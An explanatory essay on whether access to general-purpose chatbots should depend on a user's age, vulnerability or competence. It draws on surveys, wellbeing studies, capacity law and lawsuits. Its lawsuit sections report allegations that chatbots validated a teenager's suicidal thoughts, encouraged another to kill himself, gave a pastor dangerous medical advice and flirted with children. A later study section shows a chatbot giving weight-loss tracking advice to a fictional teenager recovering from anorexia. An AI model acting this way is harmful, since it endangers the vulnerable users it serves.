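# Should access to general-purpose chatbots depend on the user's vulnerability or competence?

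## What an access condition is and why chatbots have them

A general-purpose chatbot is an AI system that converses with users on almost any subject, from tax forms to quarrels with friends. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are similar. A companion chatbot is built for, or capable of, an ongoing social relationship with the user. One example is Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The two categories overlap, because users can treat ChatGPT as a friend, and some laws define companion chatbots broadly enough to include it.

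An access condition is a rule that limits who can use a chatbot, or some of its features, based on a trait of the user. The trait is usually age, but it can also be mental state, skill, profession or past behaviour. Companies have set some of these rules, and American lawmakers want more. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, plus several federal ones. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thinks many of those bills are misguided.

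### Who uses chatbots, and for what

About half of American adults use a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026. In that survey, 24% used a chatbot daily and 51% never did (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). Most use is mundane. Around four in ten adults look things up with a chatbot, and 38% of employed adults use one for work. One in ten use one for emotional support, and fewer use one for companionship.

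Only 3% of adults use Character.ai, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Many of that one in ten must therefore get emotional support from other products, presumably general-purpose ones, so a rule aimed only at apps sold as companions would miss most of this use.

Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. The most common uses were finding information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and entertainment (47%). Fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). A rule that barred everyone under 18 would therefore cover the 12%, some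 of whom may be at risk, but would also take a study aid from more than half of the age group. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used a chatbot at all, which matters for any rule that relies on parental supervision.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

The question of who should have access became urgent after several families blamed chatbots for the deaths of their children. Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had pushed her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to kill himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of her claims, including wrongful death, against Character Technologies, the company behind the app, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations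 are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish what the chatbot had done. No trial will establish it either, because Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They agreed at the same time to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) described as undisclosed.

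Garcia's case concerned a companion product, but the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued the maker of a general-purpose chatbot. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that he started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork, and that within months it had become his closest confidant and was validating his most self-destructive thoughts. They ask for damages, as well as safeguards for "minors and other vulnerable users".

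OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued in court that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. It said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selectively from chats that need more context. Both sides agree that Raine used ChatGPT, talked to it about suicide, and died, but they disagree about how the conversations affected him. OpenAI's defence is awkward, because if he told the chatbot about years of suicidal thoughts and it directed him to help more than 100 times, the signs of his vulnerability were in the conversations, and nobody needed to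 check his age to find them.

The Raine case is now one of a group of similar suits, which numbered 33 by the start of December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A California court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) dealt with a petition to handle the Raine case together with similar suits. The litigation is still at an early stage. The judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and it was still unclear on December 1 whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published that day.

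State governments also began suing chatbot companies in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June, Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI. It alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI for financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

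The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively calling its product safe when it was harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's reading of the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The suits also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users were children. In effect, this second charge is that OpenAI had an age rule but no serious way of applying it. The eight suits are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the states coordinated, share the same lawyers, and filed complaints with large identical passages. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune noted in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) that all the incidents may predate August 2026, when the company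 released a version for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is any less dangerous.

### The four parts of an access condition

Every access condition has four parts: a trait, a test for the trait, a threshold, and a consequence for people on the wrong side of it. A condition might apply, for example, when a 16-year-old asks a chatbot to play his girlfriend, the kind of request that worries officials. In a letter to a dozen AI companies, 44 state attorneys general cited internal Meta documents that they said had authorised the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*.

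The trait in this example is being a minor. Age is used in place of something harder to observe, such as how easily the boy might come to depend on a simulated partner. An easily checked trait used this way is called a proxy.

The test is whatever the company does to learn his age. It could accept the date of birth he gives, ask for an identity document, estimate his age from a photograph, or infer it from how he uses the product. OpenAI uses the last method, which it calls age prediction.

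The threshold consists of a cutoff, say age 18, and how sure the company must be about which side of it a user falls on. People tend to conflate the two. OpenAI gives its more protective version to users whose age it is not confident about, according to a statement that Sky News quoted in *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). That version therefore goes to users the system takes for 16 and to anyone whose age it cannot tell, including a 30-year-old.

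The consequences vary widely. The company could bar him from the chatbot. It could give him a restricted version that still explains his chemistry homework but is more cautious about romance and other subjects. It could lock only the single feature and leave the rest as it is for adults. Or it could let him continue under a parent's supervision. A bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026 would let parents set time limits and adjust privacy settings, among other controls.

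Separating a rule into its trait, test and consequence shows where people disagree. Ambrose accepts age as the trait but objects to particular tests and consequences. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users and opposes banning minors from chatbots, but favours parental controls and a "child flag", a setting that a parent switches on once, on the child's device, and that signals to apps and websites that the user is under age.

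### Three purposes that people confuse

Similar access rules can have quite different purposes. Some protect vulnerable users, meaning people whose traits or circumstances make the product more likely to harm them, or to harm them badly. The Raines want safeguards of this kind. Some kinds of vulnerability are easier to verify than others. When a group of states began investigating OpenAI in June 2026, the company said that ChatGPT now has a more protective experience for "minors and people experiencing difficult situations" (Fortune, 2026). A birth certificate can establish whether someone is a minor, but no document can establish whether someone is in a difficult situation, which may change within a day.

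Other rules require competence because the product is hard to use safely. Competence here means the ability to understand, weigh and act on what a particular decision or task requires. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in 2026. He alleged that ChatGPT had given him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often wrapped in spiritual guidance, and that he had put off seeing a doctor until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. An age limit would not have protected him. On his account, he may have lacked a way to tell when the chatbot was wrong, though one could equally say that the chatbot should have been right. This difficulty may be common. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about one adult in five felt extremely or very confident using a chatbot, which is roughly two in five of those who use one. But confidence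 is a poor measure of competence, and the most confident users may check the answers least.

A last group of rules protects other people from the user. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families of victims sued OpenAI in April, alleging that it was negligent in not alerting the authorities after it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September. The claims in all these lawsuits are allegations. The trait at issue is the user's dangerousness, and the responses to it, such as a ban or a call to the police, are meant to protect other people rather than the user. Developers who restrict their most capable models to vetted users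 have much the same aim.

Each purpose of an access rule calls for its own test and its own justification. An exam on the weaknesses of chatbots might have helped the pastor, but a capable attacker would pass it easily, and so might a well-informed adult in despair. An adult who understands the risk can object to a rule that protects only him, on the grounds that the risk is his own to take, but that objection doesn't apply to a rule that protects his neighbours.

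### Misses, wrong restrictions and base rates

Any rule will sometimes restrict the wrong people. Imagine a chatbot with 1,000 users, of whom 50 are under 18. The base rate, the share of all users who have the trait the rule targets, is 5%. Suppose the company's test correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. The company then restricts 45 of the 50 minors. The other five get the adult version, and each of them is a miss, a person the rule is meant to restrict but doesn't. The test also mistakes 95 of the 950 adults for minors. Each of them gets a wrong restriction, since the rule isn't meant for adults. In total, the company restricts 140 people, about two-thirds of whom are adults.

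Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 users have the trait. The same test catches nine of them but also restricts 99 of the other 990, so eleven of every twelve people it restricts do not have the trait. This happens because the trait is rarer, even though the test is as accurate as before. It is a minor problem for an age test on a service popular with teenagers, but a serious one for a test of anything uncommon, such as an intention to hurt someone.

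A company can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. If it treats every user whose age is in doubt as a minor, as OpenAI does, it will miss fewer minors and restrict more adults. The harm to those adults depends on what they lose. An adult who loses romantic roleplay until he proves his age has lost much less than one who loses the whole chatbot.

Even if the company could determine every user's age without error, it would still misjudge who is vulnerable, because age is only a proxy for vulnerability. It would miss every adult in crisis among the 950 and restrict any of the 50 teenagers who would have come to no harm.

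## What vulnerability means and whether chatbots harm vulnerable users more

A rule that restricts vulnerable users for their own protection assumes that we can identify them and that chatbots harm them more than they harm other people. Philosophers and regulators disagree about who counts as vulnerable. Their definitions could give different answers for each of these users: a lawyer whose husband died three weeks ago, a man diagnosed with schizophrenia who takes his medication and has been well for ten years, and a sociable, confident 17-year-old who quickly notices when a chatbot gets something wrong.

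### Four accounts of vulnerability

The simplest way to define vulnerability is to list vulnerable groups. The 1979 Belmont Report, by an American commission on the ethics of research with human subjects, named racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions as groups that warrant special attention. A similar list for chatbots would probably include the man with schizophrenia and the 17-year-old but not the lawyer. Anyone can apply such a list, which matters a great deal to people drafting rules.

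Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, report two complaints about these lists. The first is that they are too narrow if they reduce vulnerability to an inability to give informed consent, because a competent volunteer can still be harmed in a dangerous study. The second is that they are too broad once they include so many groups that nearly everybody counts as vulnerable. A label also reveals little about the individual. According to *Shared decision making in mental health*, people with mental illness may have different vulnerabilities from one another, or none at all, and the label can lead others to see all of them as incapable of making decisions.

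The political philosopher Robert Goodin started from relationships instead. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that we owe special duties to people who depend on our choices, whether or not we have promised them anything. In his sense, a person is always vulnerable to someone in particular and to a particular harm. That harm can come from inaction as well as action, according to *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the book. So the lawyer is vulnerable to OpenAI if she talks to ChatGPT every night and has nobody else to talk to, and much less so if she only uses it to draft contracts. On Goodin's account, the company has a duty to her, and excluding her is a doubtful way to meet it, since losing a service can hurt someone who relies on it.

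The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that a person can acquire and lose one by one, according to *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example of a woman in a country that limits women's reproductive rights. She is vulnerable because she lives there, not because she is a woman, and she would be more vulnerable if she were also poor and illiterate. According to *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, a layer is a disposition that may need a trigger before it does damage, and some layers can lead to others. The lawyer's bereavement is a layer that might lead to others, such as isolation or sleeplessness. The man's diagnosis may be a layer that nothing has triggered for ten years.

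Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds later classified vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human and having a body that can fail. Situational vulnerability comes from personal, social or economic circumstances that leave someone less able than others to protect their own interests, according to *Vulnerability, ageism, and health*. Pathogenic vulnerability can arise from an attempt to help, as *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* notes. If a company shut the 17-year-old out for his own protection and he moved to a less careful product, the company would have created this kind of vulnerability. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is latent, from occurrent vulnerability, which is present now. The lawyer's vulnerability is occurrent, while the man's is dispositional for now.

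### Two working definitions

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, uses a definition of vulnerability close to Luna's. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk with four drivers: poor health, life events, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor literacy or digital skills. Its examples include bereavement and mental health conditions but not being young, though the FCA does not present its list as complete. It adds that a customer with one of these characteristics will not necessarily be vulnerable.

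The FCA estimated that 46% of British adults had at least one of them in February 2020, and 53% that October, during the pandemic. By May 2024 it was 49%, or 26.4 million people, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025). Such a broad definition is workable because the FCA wants firms to respond to it by training their staff, designing products carefully and being flexible about customers' needs. A customer who gets extra care she did not need loses very little. If the same definition determined access to chatbots, about half the adult population would face restrictions. The FCA also suggests that firms avoid the word "vulnerable" with customers, who may not want the label. A chatbot company that moves someone to a restricted version on these grounds has in effect applied the label, whatever it calls the version.

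The European Union's AI Act takes a narrower approach. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended the harm, according to Recital 29 in the Act's preamble.

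The AI Act does not define vulnerability, so the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain whom the article covers. It covers older people and everyone under 18. Disability includes long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, keep people from taking part in society on equal terms. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not count, because anyone may experience it. Bereavement presumably doesn't count for the same reason, though Article 5(1)(a), a separate ban on manipulative techniques, could still protect the lawyer.

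The table applies each definition to the three users.

| Definition | Recently bereaved lawyer | Stable man with schizophrenia | Confident 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence (Goodin) | Yes, if she relies on the chatbot and has little other support | Only if he relies on it | Only if he relies on it |
| Layers (Luna) | Yes, for now | One layer, perhaps never triggered | Depends on his other circumstances |
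| Source (Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds) | Situational and occurrent | Inherent and dispositional | Inherent to his stage of development, mostly dispositional |
| FCA | Has a listed characteristic | Has a listed characteristic, but may not be vulnerable | Not because of his age alone |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Probably not | Probably, as a disability | Yes |

The two regulators differ most over the lawyer and the teenager, largely because they have different purposes. A ban needs boundaries that a company can identify in advance, which makes age easier to use than grief. A duty of care can apply to whatever circumstances arise. Both regulators put the burden on the firm and do not use their definitions of vulnerability to deny anyone access.

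Galli and Novelli, two legal scholars, think the AI Act misses a more basic kind of vulnerability, which is present in every interaction between a person and an AI system and varies with how the system is designed and used. They would read the Act's phrase "specific social situation" broadly enough to include it. If they are right, all three of our users are vulnerable to a chatbot built to keep them talking. That is a reason to regulate the design of chatbots, but it doesn't help a company decide which users to restrict.

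### Whether the same advice is riskier for some people

The claim that chatbots harm vulnerable users more can mean that each vulnerable user runs a higher risk, or that vulnerable users suffer most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them vulnerable by some definition. If one in ten of the vulnerable users and one in 200 of the others come to harm, that makes two vulnerable users and about five others. A vulnerable user runs twenty times the risk of anyone else, but a rule that excluded all 20 would prevent only two of the seven cases. A wider definition of vulnerability would let the rule prevent more of the harm, but it would also exclude more people who would never have been harmed.

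In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about individual risk. They put 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One question was how to tell whether a house is too expensive. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Those in the high group had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The chatbots weren't given the client profiles, so both ratings were of the same answer.

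For a generic user, o3 rated the answers about 5 ("safe"), compared with about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Scores fell for all three models and in both subjects. For example, GPT-5's financial advice fell from 5.04 to 3.22, and Claude's health advice from 4.98 to 2.82. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores for health advice fell by up to one point and scores for financial advice barely changed. For the least vulnerable clients, scores were usually higher than for the generic user.

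For example, one invented client was a 17-year-old who had recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia and asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The chatbot recommended eating fewer calories than she burned, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist every fortnight. This is ordinary advice for most people, but tracking her body in this way could trigger a relapse. The chatbot did advise anyone with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end of its answer.

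The second published example is less convincing. A man who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. The chatbot told him to put the money in a savings account, which Kempermann and colleagues call harmful because his debt costs far more than savings earn. But the chatbot's next step was to pay off any debt charging more than about 7 or 8%. The answer may have been too complicated for him, as they also argue, but its advice about the debt was sound.

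Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, as Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge, and three invented clients per level for each theme are not a sample of any real population. The instructions to o3 are a more serious problem, because they allowed it to score an answer one point lower than the ordinary scoring rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user was not. As much as half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. A drop is still plausible, because the anorexia case would worry most clinicians, but its size deserves little weight. Because the clients were invented, the study also did not measure whether real users would follow the advice or be harmed by it.

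A second study by the same team tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. For each theme, 100 regular chatbot users ranked 14 facts, such as income, health and family situation, by how likely they were to mention them, and ten professionals ranked the same facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. The team then added one, three or five of the top-ranked facts to each question. With more facts, scores for answers to highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but they were still about a point lower when the judge knew the whole profile.

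Users and professionals largely chose the same facts. On health questions, an average of 4.5 of their top five matched. If people do as they say, users already tend to mention what professionals would ask about, and disclosing a little makes the advice safer. But people may not reveal what they say they would, and each test consisted of a single question. A real user might mention the anorexia in the fourth message, or might have mentioned it last month to a chatbot that remembers it.

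### Why a million users in crisis do not show that chatbots harm them

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers real users, which avoids the problem of invented ones. It estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is over a million people and 0.07% is more than half a million. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the figures substantially.

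These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT causes their distress. Even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health, OpenAI would still find users planning suicide, because some people in any population of that size are doing so in any week, and it would find more of them as more people signed up. Distress may also lead people to chatbots, for example if they can't afford a therapist or can't face telling a friend. To establish harm, one would have to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. The figures don't rule out harm either, because the weekly share could still be 0.15% if ChatGPT pushed some users towards suicide and talked others out of it.

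Alongside the estimates, OpenAI published test results that bear on Galli and Novelli's point about design. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI designed the tests, and they measure the model's replies, not whether users fared better. But the results do suggest that the danger to a person in crisis depends partly on which version of the model answers.

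*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The trial randomly assigned them to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were also lonelier at the end. But the trial did not assign how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may have talked to it more. For its best-known finding, about time spent, the trial is therefore no better at separating cause from effect than a survey that follows people over time. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

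Evidence about delusions is thinner, but it concerns people much more like the man with schizophrenia. In a 2026 paper, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, since clinicians may not have asked about chatbots and patients may not have mentioned them. But a note that a patient's delusions worsened while he was using a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used chatbots, so the risk for those who did can't be calculated from this search.

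There are first-hand accounts of dependence among teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. Users described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence, neglected schoolwork and chatbots that replaced friends. They felt guilt or grief even when they knew the chatbot was artificial, which counts against the idea that being well informed makes a 17-year-old safe.

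The posts can't show how common any of this is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, and told the AI model that extracted the quotations to prioritize dependence and similar troubles. A teenager who used a chatbot for a month and got bored would probably not appear in the data. The researchers also used an AI model to judge which posts were likely to come from teenagers, and did not verify anyone's age.

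### The evidence that chatbots help

Many young people who consult chatbots about their mental health say that it helps. McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025 and found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of benefit, because young people might be just as satisfied with a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. But they are a reason not to assume that young people in distress get nothing from chatbots.

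A randomised trial provides better evidence, though for a different kind of product. In 2025 Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College had trained to provide therapy. They randomly assigned 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, 31% among those with anxiety and 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder, in each case more than on the waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, since it offers people nothing in the meantime. Researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, which they don't do for ordinary ChatGPT users.

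General-purpose chatbots have done less well. In a trial with 2,302 British adults, published in late 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had participants discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Three-quarters of them later reported following its advice, but they had no lasting improvement in well-being over a comparison group. The participants represented the general public, so the trial doesn't show how chatbots affect people in serious trouble, who have more room to improve and more to lose from bad advice. People's readiness to follow advice would make a good chatbot more useful and a bad one more dangerous.

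A protective rule would often exclude the people who might benefit most from chatbots. Every participant in the Therabot trial had a mental health problem or a high risk of one, so a rule barring such people would have excluded them all. Kempermann and colleagues, who studied risk, also expect chatbots to become an important source of advice for vulnerable people who have trouble reaching a professional. Without a chatbot, even one that gives mediocre answers, these people may get no advice.

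The trials provide the least evidence about the people at greatest risk, because the Therabot team understandably excluded anyone with active psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Rogers and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where researchers exclude groups they consider vulnerable and doctors then lack good information about how to treat them. The man with schizophrenia belongs to a group in which a few dozen people appear to have come to harm, and no trial described here shows whether a chatbot would help him.

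The case of the invented girl recovering from anorexia is better understood, and it doesn't support denying her access. Therabot reduced symptoms in adults at risk of eating disorders, while an ordinary chatbot with no information about her history gave her a weight-loss plan. She is equally vulnerable with either chatbot, but they differ in how developers built them and whether they have information about her illness.

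## What competence means and whether it protects users

A company could try to protect the girl recovering from anorexia by giving its chatbot more information about her. It could also admit only people who are competent to use a chatbot. Competence can mean legal capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. It can also mean AI literacy, which is skill in using AI systems: knowing how they fail, asking clear questions and checking the answers. Or it can mean professional expertise in the subject of the conversation, such as medicine.

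Competence can mean AI literacy, knowledge of a subject or legal capacity, and a person can have one without the others. A retired baker might believe that ChatGPT copies its answers from a reliable encyclopedia. He would fail any test of AI literacy, but he would notice a bread recipe with ten times too much salt, and no court would doubt his capacity to decide what to bake. The Florida pastor who sued over ChatGPT's medical advice presumably had legal capacity but no medical expertise.

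Competence is different from vulnerability. A baker might use a chatbot only for recipes and crossword clues, and rely on his daughter for help with money and doctors, so a wrong answer would do him little harm. A recently bereaved lawyer might know how chatbots fail, because she checks the contracts that ChatGPT drafts for her, but still depend on it for company. A test of AI literacy would exclude the baker and admit the lawyer, although she is at greater risk.

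### Legal capacity

Doctors and courts have the most developed tests of competence, because they often must decide whether a patient may refuse treatment. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that these tests examine: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to one's own situation, and reasoning about the options.

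Suppose ChatGPT has told a man that his chest pain can wait until Monday, and he is deciding whether to believe it. He understands the relevant information if he can explain that chatbots are sometimes wrong. He appreciates it if he accepts that this chatbot may be wrong about his own pain. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months might understand the information without appreciating it. The man can reason about the choice if he can weigh the risk of an unnecessary trip to hospital against the risk of an untreated heart attack.

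England and Wales have a similar test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The Act presumes that everyone aged 16 or over has capacity, so anyone who doubts it must show otherwise. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help him do so, and an unwise decision does not prove incapacity. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Lawyers call this a functional test because it depends on what someone can do.

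Under this test, the man with schizophrenia keeps the right to decide unless his illness prevents him from doing one of those four things. The confident 17-year-old is presumed competent, which fits awkwardly with rules that would keep him off a chatbot because of his age. The baker's false belief about ChatGPT does not count against him, since no impairment causes it.

English judges have already applied the Act to internet use. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for handling the internet* (2019) describes a 2019 case in which Mr Justice Cobb considered whether a man with a learning disability could make his own decisions about the internet and social media. He treated this separately from whether the man could decide whom to have contact with, according to *Duties and Powers of Care Providers* (2026). The man needed to understand, for example, that other people could pass on pictures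 he shared, and that people online may not be who they claim to be. A similar list for chatbots would need to include different points, such as that a chatbot can invent facts and may agree with whatever a user tells it.

Even a careful assessment of one person can end in disagreement. In a 2021 case, a psychiatrist who had been involved for a long time reported that a young man lacked capacity to decide about his internet use. The judge found too little evidence for that and ruled against daily checks of his devices, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge reaches different conclusion to psychiatrist*.

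### Whether the standard should rise with the risk

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that a decision should require more ability when more is at stake. On this view, a confused patient might be competent to agree to a harmless blood test but not to refuse life-saving surgery. They reasoned that an assessor can err by taking a decision away from someone who is able to make it, or by leaving it with someone who is not. The second error does more harm when the danger is greater, so the assessor should then be more certain of the patient's ability before leaving the decision with them.

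Critics object that a patient could then be competent to accept an operation but, with the same understanding of it, incompetent to refuse it. They suspect that a sliding scale lets doctors override choices they dislike by calling the patient incompetent. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry because accepting and refusing carry different risks. That is a fair answer in principle, but it means an assessor can't set the standard until he knows what the patient wants, which is when he is most tempted to set it too high.

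Applied to chatbots, the sliding scale supports the common-sense view that asking about yeast should require less competence than asking about stopping lithium. It also implies that any competence condition should depend on the question, since the same person could ask both questions from one account.

### The objection from disability rights

Some disability advocates reject capacity tests altogether. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that functional tests of capacity violate it. The committee argued that authorities discriminate against disabled people when applying these tests, that the tests depend on one person accurately assessing the inner workings of another's mind, and that anyone who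 fails loses a basic right. It wanted governments to help disabled people make their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them.

Defenders of capacity tests reply that help is not always enough. A man in a coma is not making a choice that anyone could support. Somebody will decide for him, whatever the law calls it, and a test at least limits when others may do so. A test can also protect people from choices that an illness produces, as when someone in a manic episode gives away his savings. This reply is strong for such extreme cases. It is a weaker defense of the English rule that an impairment must cause the inability, because two people equally unable to weigh a decision are treated differently if only one has an impairment.

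British courts have recently given more weight to the wishes of people who fail the test. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that people who lack capacity to decide where they live can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2026* (2026). But those who consent lose the protection of Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which limits detention.

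The defenders' best examples, such as a person in a coma, have little in common with ordinary chatbot users. Someone who can type a question and read the answer can usually benefit from a clearer explanation or a warning. A company could avoid singling out disabled people by testing every user, but the test would still exclude many people with intellectual disabilities, which may raise problems under discrimination law.

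### One test for thousands of decisions

Capacity law assesses whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time, and it treats even closely related decisions separately. Solicitors Journal's *XY, Re* reports a case about a 29-year-old autistic man whose welfare deputies, whom a court had authorized to make certain decisions for him, disagreed with others about the extent of their authority. The judge held that a standard order appointing welfare deputies does not cover internet and social media use.

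People use chatbots for far more varied decisions than these. In one day, a woman might ask ChatGPT to shorten an email, say whether her daughter's rash looks serious, advise her on lending her brother $5,000, and speak as her late father. A company that tested her only at sign-up would have to apply one standard to all four requests. A standard strict enough for the rash would stop many people from using the chatbot to shorten emails, but lowering it to suit the email would leave users unprotected when they made the other three requests.

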